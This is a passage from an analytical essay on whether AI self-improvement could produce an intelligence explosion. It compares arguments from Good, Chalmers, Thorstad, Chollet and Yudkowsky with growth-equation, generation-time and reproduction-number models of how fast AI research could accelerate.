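Building a successor involves both kinds of work. Trying out changes on small models, the second of the six steps in making a language model, closely resembles TasteVal. Deciding what the next model should do better, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, is more like Epoch's tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, partly to show which of them a rising benchmark score covers. It notes that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

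Results from tests of entire research projects have so far been closer to Epoch's picture than to TasteVal's. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies, a very small sample, in which agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's own authors graded the output. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They completed all of the engineering without human help, but the research fell short. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen of Epoch AI used a separate test called InnovationEval and also concluded, on early evidence, that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

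Choosing which problem to work on is harder to test than any of this, because the outcome may take years to arrive. A benchmark called TASTE, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, uses expert opinion instead. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Models did worse at this than human researchers, though only the humans had been able to discuss and revise their judgements. Even with that advantage, the researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers only an estimated 77 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. A laboratory that let a model choose its research problems would therefore have trouble telling whether the model was choosing well.

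## When designing successors makes progress accelerate

Suppose a laboratory trusted a model's judgement enough to let it design the next model without help. I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The first part of this follows almost directly from how Good defined the machine. But he didn't say how much better the second machine would be than the first, or how long it would take to build, and the explosion depends on both. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defends the idea of an explosion but treats it as an open problem about returns on investment, namely whether an AI that puts its gains into improving itself will make larger or smaller gains next.

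Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. It levels off if k is below one and keeps growing if k is above one. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Good's argument shows only that one improvement leads to another, just as one neutron can lead to another even in a pile far too small to sustain a reaction.

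### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis: if one system is more intelligent than another, it is also better at designing intelligent systems, by a proportionate amount. He considers this the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. It only has to hold for some type of system we can build, and for enough steps to reach AI++.

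Chalmers also lists ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, each gain might be smaller than the last, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Gains that are proportionate on one scale of intelligence will also almost certainly not be proportionate on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one, so the thesis means little until someone specifies the scale.

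Even if the thesis holds, superintelligence may come slowly. Suppose each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers offers as an example. Getting there would take 49 generations, or 98 years at two years each. Chalmers gets a much faster result mostly by assuming that each generation also runs twice as fast as the one before. The first step then takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and infinitely many steps would fit into four years if physics allowed it.

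As evidence for the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would continue through a long series of successors. Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little support, though they don't refute it.

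### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad's broader complaint is that an intelligence explosion needs extremely fast growth to continue for a very long time. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, so most defenders assume faster than exponential growth. Such growth occurs, but it tends to stop. In a famous 1960 model, world population became infinite by 2026, but in the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

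He argues that a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first, and says this is a feature of the problem, so it will affect artificial researchers too.
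- **One slow component can hold up the rest.** If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the last tenth can't shrink at all, the algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast.
- **Physical limits intervene.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

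Stronger versions of the singularity hypothesis need stronger evidence. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, distinguish a strong version from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Similarly, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that recursive self-improvement could change models' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

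Thorstad's point about hardware depends partly on the scale used to measure progress, as Chalmers's remark about logarithms suggests. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, models trained with a fixed amount of compute gain about 7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The same progress is linear on the index and exponential in efficiency, so linear gains on a benchmark don't show that the self-improvement loop behind them is weak. They do make it harder to argue that a system with a thousand times the effective compute would have godlike powers, and Thorstad is right to ask for that argument.

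### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, disputed Good's inference on different grounds in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet argued that people depend on books, computers, mathematics and one another to design AI. Civilisation as a whole will therefore build the first superhuman AI, and that AI will be no more able to build a better one by itself than any of us is. He also pointed out that recursive self-improvement is common. Manufacturing robots are used to make better manufacturing robots, and a larger empire can raise a larger army to expand further. He argued that these loops don't explode because other parts of the system become bottlenecks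 or counteract them. His main example was science, where by his account physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000.

Yudkowsky usually replies by asking why the same argument wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. They too depend on their environment, and nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee's abilities that humans would never reach the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed everything human civilisation had learned about Go in three days of self-play. He cites the exponential growth of the world economy against the claim that self-improving systems progress linearly.

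The first reply counts against the idea that human ability is a limit, though it doesn't show that an AI would improve quickly. The second is weaker than it looks, because people designed AlphaGo Zero and the rules of Go gave it a perfect evaluator. The third refutes the claim that progress is linear, but steady exponential growth isn't an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, and blames human bureaucracies.

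Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the most useful part of the exchange, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, while their experiments still had to run on computers. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. His question turns a dispute about the nature of intelligence into one about how much more progress a given increase in research labour would bring.

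### The growth equation

That quantity appears in a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when it takes half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Let L be the number of researchers, and let Ȧ be the amount by which A rises in a given time. Leaving out a constant, the model is

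Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.7, they make about 1.6 times as much, because they sometimes duplicate one another's work or wait for the same machines. Yudkowsky's guess of 50 times the progress from 1,000 times the labour implies a λ of about 0.57, while Chollet's claim implies a λ near zero.

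The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. To keep growth constant, a company has to keep hiring researchers.

Now suppose AI does the research on a fixed supply of compute. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run about twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives

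Ȧ ∝ A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. This means progress accelerates if the growing population of AI researchers more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the work.

For example, take λ as 0.7 and β as 0.5. When A doubles, the extra researchers raise the growth rate by 62 percent, and the harder problems cut it by 29 percent. The net effect is a rise of 15 percent, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 0.9 instead, harder problems cut the growth rate by 46 percent, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases develop like this:

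| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 3.5 years |

If r is 1.2, the doubling times add up to 7.7 years, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. Real systems stop well before that. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect friction to turn such a curve into an S shape, but say nobody knows when the slowdown would start for AI research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once each round of the loop couldn't get any shorter.

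The bottom row of the table shows that a loop can fail Good's test and still be very powerful. With r at 0.8, efficiency rises a thousandfold in twenty years without any more chips or people. If a fixed staff of humans did the work instead, with β still at 0.9 and the first doubling again taking a year, the same rise would take about 590 years.

### Whether ideas get harder too fast

The equation also shows that growth can accelerate if the number of researchers rises fast enough, even though Thorstad is right, in his point about fishing, that AI researchers can't make the problems easier. Take his example of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. From 1971 to 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and companies kept the doublings going by putting in about eighteen times as much effort. That is about four doublings of effort for more than twenty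 doublings of transistors. If chip researchers had been programs whose number doubled every time the transistor count did, there would have been vastly more labour than needed to keep pace.

In the equation, each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of output, so the loop accelerates if λ/β is above one. This ratio was about five for chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill collected estimates of it for AI software that ranged from 0.8 to 3.5. Their later figure of 1.2 is also for λ/β, so it is not the same quantity as the r of 1.2 in the table. With λ at 0.7, a ratio of 1.2 would make r about 1.12.

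The step from A to L is also open to question. On the EA Forum, a reader of the paper by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson objected that two copies of an AI system aren't like two new researchers, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented researcher would start with the same background but could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few copies would be nearly as good as a few new colleagues, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would suffer from groupthink.

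This is an argument about λ, whose value may depend on the number of copies. The first hundred Avas could each take on a neglected problem, but the next hundred thousand would need as many more problems that didn't depend on one another's results, and enough compute to run the experiments. How far labour can replace that compute is still unknown.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues conclude that Good's conjecture has become "a question of parameters". This is progress because people who disagree can at least argue about the same numbers, though so far those numbers come from a period when humans did the research.

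### Adding up the loops

The equation includes only the number of AI researchers, but a gain in efficiency can also make each one more capable and may help research in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a more general rule based on elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 percent rise in the input raises the output by 0.5 percent. They multiply the elasticities of all the steps in a feedback loop to find its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is greater than 1.

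Their basic model has two loops. In the first, existing efficiency directly makes new improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. With C for capability, the condition is

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(Ȧ, A) is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, and so on. Suppose this first elasticity is 0.5. Suppose also that 1 percent more efficiency makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability brings 0.5 percent more improvements. The core loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the total is 0.9, and growth slows. If the last elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the core loop has a strength of 0.56 and the total is 1.06, so growth accelerates.

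This rule does not depend on the scale chosen for intelligence. Stretching the scale of C makes capability seem to respond more strongly to algorithms and research less strongly to capability, but the product of the two responses stays the same.

### How close the loop is to accelerating

To apply the rule to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three terms that has to exceed 1:

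1. **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled every year, so this is 1.
2. **The response of research to capability**, which is how much research productivity rises for each extra unit on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence on this.
3. **The response of capability to efficiency**, which they take from the 6.5 index points gained for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute.

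The second term therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more unit of capability must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is one unit above Opus 4.7 on the index, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 is 16 units higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9 percent per unit. Staff would have had to report a ninefold gain to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate,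 and faster work on individual tasks usually speeds up research as a whole by a smaller amount.

However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 units raised productivity by only 20 percent in total. To reach the fourfold gain, each of the other 8 would then have to raise it by 16 percent, which is slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but they don't rule this out in the near future.

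The threshold is also less certain than 15 percent makes it sound. They cite several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the choice makes a large difference if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the estimate | Productivity gain needed per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, for small training runs | 42% |
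| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, for the largest runs | 18% |
| 3 times | Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 15% |
| 10 times | Ho, 2026, for all stages of training | 7% |

With the last figure, a gain of 9 percent per unit would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, because companies now run many coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again.

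Another way to estimate the second term gives a more pessimistic answer. Older work on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one more unit on the index is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. How much this gain helps research depends on the share of the research budget that goes to running AI. If the gain is 30 percent, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If it is 15 percent, even the entire budget would barely be enough. No company publishes this share. It has been rising quickly at OpenAI, but was probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

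All this makes the calibration more useful as a list of what to measure than as a judgment about whether progress will accelerate. It also fits the forecasts that METR collected in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8 percent.

### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

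A total above 1 can later fall below it, because elasticities can change as the loop runs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part takes 50 units of compute. Making the first part ten times as efficient cuts the compute needed from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, and no further improvement to that part can bring it below 50. The loop might accelerate strongly at first and then stall, which they call a growth spurt.

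A low ceiling has the same effect. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running models more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures. This would make spurts likely. An observer would have trouble telling a spurt in progress from the start of an explosion.

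Bottlenecks make just as much difference in models of the whole economy. In one model, Davidson and colleagues find that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. But the calculation assumes that tasks only humans can do never hold up the rest. Without that assumption, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth trails off, unless automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to compensate. They also note that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach explosive growth.

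### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert expects friction of this kind to win. His case for "lossy self-improvement" relies partly on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture about the limits of parallel work. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose agents can do 95 percent of a research project in parallel and a person has to do the other 5 percent. A hundred agents would make the project about 17 times faster, and ten thousand would make it about 20 times faster. Lambert likewise argues that many people can direct three or four agents, but few can get much out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks every morning. In the growth equation, λ therefore falls towards zero as the number of agents rises, so r eventually drops below 1 even in a loop where it starts above 1.

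The human share of the work need not stay at 5 percent. If models learn to direct other models, that share could fall, and at 1 percent the limit would be a 100-fold speedup. Interconnects argues that the models will soon have the same problem, because they all draw on similar ideas. Whether that is true depends on how varied and well chosen their ideas are, and there is still little evidence on research taste.

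Lambert also argues that an agent can lower a model's test loss overnight, but that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model people find more useful. He says more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving one number. He therefore expects agents to make laboratories much better at improving their current approaches, but doubts that agents will find the next ones.

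An earlier essay, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, from April 2025, bases similar doubts on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. β represents this effect, which stops acceleration only if β is larger than λ. The essay also proposes testing for an explosion by watching how companies divide their compute. If extra research compute produced runaway gains, companies would move compute from serving customers to research, so a falling research share would count against an explosion. This test is reasonable but not decisive, because a company may have to serve customers first to earn the revenue for its next chips.

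Lambert expects roughly linear progress. If he means progress in scores on something like the Epoch index, his forecast is compatible with efficiency multiplying by the same factor every year, which is the r = 1 case. He might then be predicting the same thing as someone who expects steady exponential growth in efficiency. Both would disagree with Good, whose prediction requires scores on the index to rise at an increasing rate.

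### Acceleration in research skills alone

Even if progress did accelerate, it might do so for only some abilities. The core loop requires AI to get better only at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. The condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate includes only the narrow ones. Broad capabilities might not accelerate too if, for instance, they depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

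Chalmers had made much the same distinction in 2010. He showed that his argument needs only some capacity G, such as programming skill, that improves the ability to create systems with more of G. It does not require a general notion of intelligence. A capacity H that people care about for other reasons will explode along with G only if the two are correlated. He thought such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

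Narrow acceleration would probably appear first in work that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Both are in areas where checking is unusually easy. But they show only that AI is strong in those areas, which could be the result of ordinary scaling without a feedback loop.

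Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A laboratory's training costs could then fall sharply and its agents' benchmark scores rise sharply, while its models became only slightly better at running a business or advising a patient. A narrow acceleration might still become broad. For example, a system built only to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release, which would quickly make AI better at those other tasks too.

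## How the length of each round limits growth

When r is 1.2, the growth equation gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, but only because it treats progress as continuous, with every gain speeding up research immediately. In a laboratory, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can help with the next one, and this can take months. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, analysed this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought in August 2026. He found that growth can still be faster than exponential, but that a singularity in the mathematical sense becomes much harder to reach.

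### Finite steps

Let Aₙ be capability after n rounds, and suppose the gain in each round depends on capability at its start:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

For example, let f(A) be A², let A start at 1, and let each round take a year. Capability is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than 3 million after five. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after exactly one year. In the stepwise version, capability stays finite after any number of years because it has grown by only a finite number of finite gains. A steeper f makes the numbers larger but still finite.

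A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds before some date, which is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, his theorem is that capability goes to infinity in finite time exactly when

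Σ Tₙ < ∞ and Σ ΔAₙ = ∞

Capability passes every level by some finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never passes a fixed limit. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and their combined gains take capability past every level.

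Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but although the rounds keep getting shorter, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity however large the gain per round. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is hardly different, and brings a gain of only 1/n. All the rounds fit into about 101 years and the gains add up without bound, so this loop reaches infinity within that time.

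### Solomonoff's four years

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, built the classic model of shrinking rounds. He started from the observation that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he argued, it would double in two. His equations are

dc/dt = R·x

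d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

where c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, x is the computing power per dollar, and R is yearly spending on AI. Spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. Suppose a year's spending at the starting prices buys AI equal to a tenth of the human community. Then c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Cutting the spending to a tenth only delays this to a little over 21 years. Solomonoff did not take the result literally. He wrote that infinity "is a bit high", but thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years very likely.

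Ord retells the idea in rounds. AI researchers work on doubling the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the total is the same as in Chalmers's example of generations that keep doubling in speed:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Both conditions of the theorem hold, so speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. (Solomonoff's paper does not contain this sequence. Chalmers quotes it from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.)

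Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory has to make the chips. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it takes a month, and so does every later round.

| Shortest possible round | Speed after four years | Speed after five years | Growth from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | | |
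| One month | 64 times | 262,144 times | Doubles every month |
| Six months | 16 times | 64 times | Doubles every six months |
| One year | 8 times | 16 times | Doubles every year |

Any minimum round length, even one second, prevents a singularity. Growth becomes exponential instead, and its rate depends on the minimum. This growth can still be fast. If each round doubles computer speed, a one-month minimum still allows computers to become 4,096 times as fast each year.

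Ord thinks it very likely that rounds have some minimum length. The loops in AI development vary widely in length. Replacing the current technology for printing chips takes decades, improving pre-training takes months, and rewriting an agent's harness can take seconds. Davidson and colleagues likewise give the software loop the shortest delays and chip production the longest, because someone has to build the factories. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. For example, 80 rounds of rewriting the harness in the Darwin Gödel Machine seem to have helped less than switching to a new model.

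Once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth depends on the gain per round. It is linear if each round adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds a fixed percentage quite plausible. In the scenario he describes, progress starts as an exponential at human speed, becomes faster than exponential while machines take over the work and shorten the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off.

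### Why doubling times can mislead

People often look for a singularity in doubling times, because in a continuous model, doubling times that keep halving, such as ten years, five years and two and a half, have a finite sum. In a model with rounds, this method can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose every round takes a year, and capability doubles in the first, rises fourfold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. Dividing each year by the number of doublings in it gives average doubling times of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Someone who continued that series and added it up would wrongly predict infinite capability after two years.

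If each round of self-improvement takes a year and halves the doubling time, the first year contains one doubling, the second contains two of six months each, and the third contains four of three months each. After four years capability has risen 32,768-fold, but it is still finite. Counting each doubling time only once is a mistake because it leaves out the repeated doublings within a round. Doubling time combines the length of a round with the size of its gain, and only shortening the rounds can produce a singularity.

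In continuous models, there is very little room between exponential growth and a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let knowledge drive computing power and computing power add to knowledge. If computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. If it rose with the square of knowledge, because there were more computers as well as better ones, there was a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then explored the gap between the two:

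| Equation | Solution, starting from x = 1 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x | eᵗ | No |
| dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | exp(eᵗ − 1) | No |
| dx/dt = x(1 + (log x)²) | exp(tan t) | Yes, at t ≈ 1.57 |
| dx/dt = x^1.01 | (100/(100 − t))¹⁰⁰ | Yes, at t = 100 |

The second equation gives an exponential of an exponential, which outgrows any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. The third becomes infinite at a finite date, but at t = 1 it has reached only 4.7, while the second has reached 5.6. Someone comparing the two curves at that point would probably mistake the second for the one that becomes infinite.

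Sandberg (2009) reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that Kurzweil favoured growth of the second kind. Kurzweil argued that the value of a network to each of its n users grows as log n, so its total value grows as n log n. He also doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord's stepwise model makes this narrow exception the default case. Growth in the model is faster than exponential whenever doubling capability more than doubles the gain per round, but it becomes singular only if the rounds shrink towards zero length fast enough. For instance, if capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. It would never become infinite, although the pattern might look like the approach to a singularity.

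The result also holds if progress is continuous, as it may be when many teams work in parallel and some improvement arrives every day. Ord considers a smooth version in which the rate of progress today depends on capability some fixed time ago, and that fixed delay is enough to rule out a singularity.

A more serious objection is that hardly anyone expects infinite capability. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of the singularity but notes that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also points out that a growth model can be accurate for a long time before it reaches the infinity where it fails, and compares this to Newton's theory of gravity. Ord agrees and stresses that progress without a singularity could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance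 about speed and is most useful for identifying generation time as something to measure.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a model of AI research itself. Suppose a laboratory's AI becomes slightly better than it would otherwise have been. The better AI makes research more productive, which adds to the lead after a delay. But the laboratory also reaches harder problems sooner, which reduces the lead. A reproduction number compares the two effects:

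R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. A small lead grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1.2, R is 1.25, so the lead grows. When capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, R plays the same role as λ/β in the growth equation.

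The delay limits how fast a lead can grow. If research proceeds at speed v and an improvement takes time τ to come back as better research, the lead's growth rate s satisfies

s + vσ = vσR·e^(−sτ)

s can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however large v becomes, so a lead can multiply by at most R in each cycle. If R is 1.25 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can multiply by at most 1.56 a year, no matter how many chips and researchers the laboratory adds. Shortening the cycle to three months raises that yearly limit to 2.44.

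A loop that has only just passed the threshold may be impossible to notice. If R is 1.05, the cycle takes six months, and vσ is 0.2 a year, a lead grows by about 0.9 percent a year and takes more than 70 years to double. Benchmark scores are far too noisy to show growth this slow.

Progress can also be fast with R below 1. Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, starting from a baseline in which AI with broad competence across tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) arrives in 24 years. Superintelligence is a second, higher point on the same scale. The peak values of R follow from his formulas:

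| Feedback strength, a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, R never comes near 1, yet feedback shortens the last stage by 19 years. In the third, R is barely above 1, and only for a while, but AGI arrives in little more than half the time. Progress can also be fast without feedback. If more people and compute raised the baseline rate of research tenfold, AGI would arrive in 2.4 years with no feedback, sooner than in the bottom row.

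In every simulation that crosses the threshold, R later falls back below 1, because research gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current methods. A new architecture could raise that limit and start another period of amplification. The dates are only illustrations, because Burtsev took the baseline from surveys of experts and chose the values of a, which nobody has measured.

In the model, improvements can amplify across a group of laboratories even if they would die out in each one alone, so inspecting one company at a time can miss the growth. Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.8 at the same laboratory and 0.3 at its rival, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.8, but together they turn each unit into 1.1. For larger groups,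 Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue. In his simulation of three openly connected research groups, each individually below 1, superintelligence follows AGI in 2.8 years. With three secretive laboratories it takes 6.1 years, although they put in more effort.

### Timing the rounds

These results imply that whether an AI designs its successor alone is separate from whether R is above 1, though the operational definition might seem to link them. If an AI did this while R was 0.5, the benefits of each improvement would die away. R could be above 1 even in a laboratory full of people, because χ depends on how well good ideas get through the process, whoever checks them. Even an endless series of machine-designed successors would produce a mathematical singularity only if the length of each round shrank towards zero.

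An auditor who established that AI had designed a successor would need to record how long the round took. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. The laboratories would need a common rule for when a round ends. In Burtsev's model, a round ends when the improvement starts to help with research. A company may use a model internally before releasing it, so the time between public releases could be a poor measure of how long a round takes.

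Several rounds of such data wouldn't prove that an explosion was under way, because whether a series has a finite sum depends on all of its terms, including those still to come. Ord considers an elasticity above 1 limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests also watching how the elasticity changes and how much shorter the rounds could still get.

### Choosing a scale for intelligence

Measuring the gain in each round is harder than timing it. Thorstad points out that a singularity hypothesis must first specify which quantity grows, and researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. Even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide how much more intelligent each system was than the one ranked below it.

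Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on how skill is measured. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy calls the improvement of chess programs "remarkably linear" over more than 30 years and, like Thorstad, uses this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The post measures skill in Elo points, which Ord notes are logarithms of the odds of winning. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly on this scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by a third every year and are about 5,600 times as high after 30 years.

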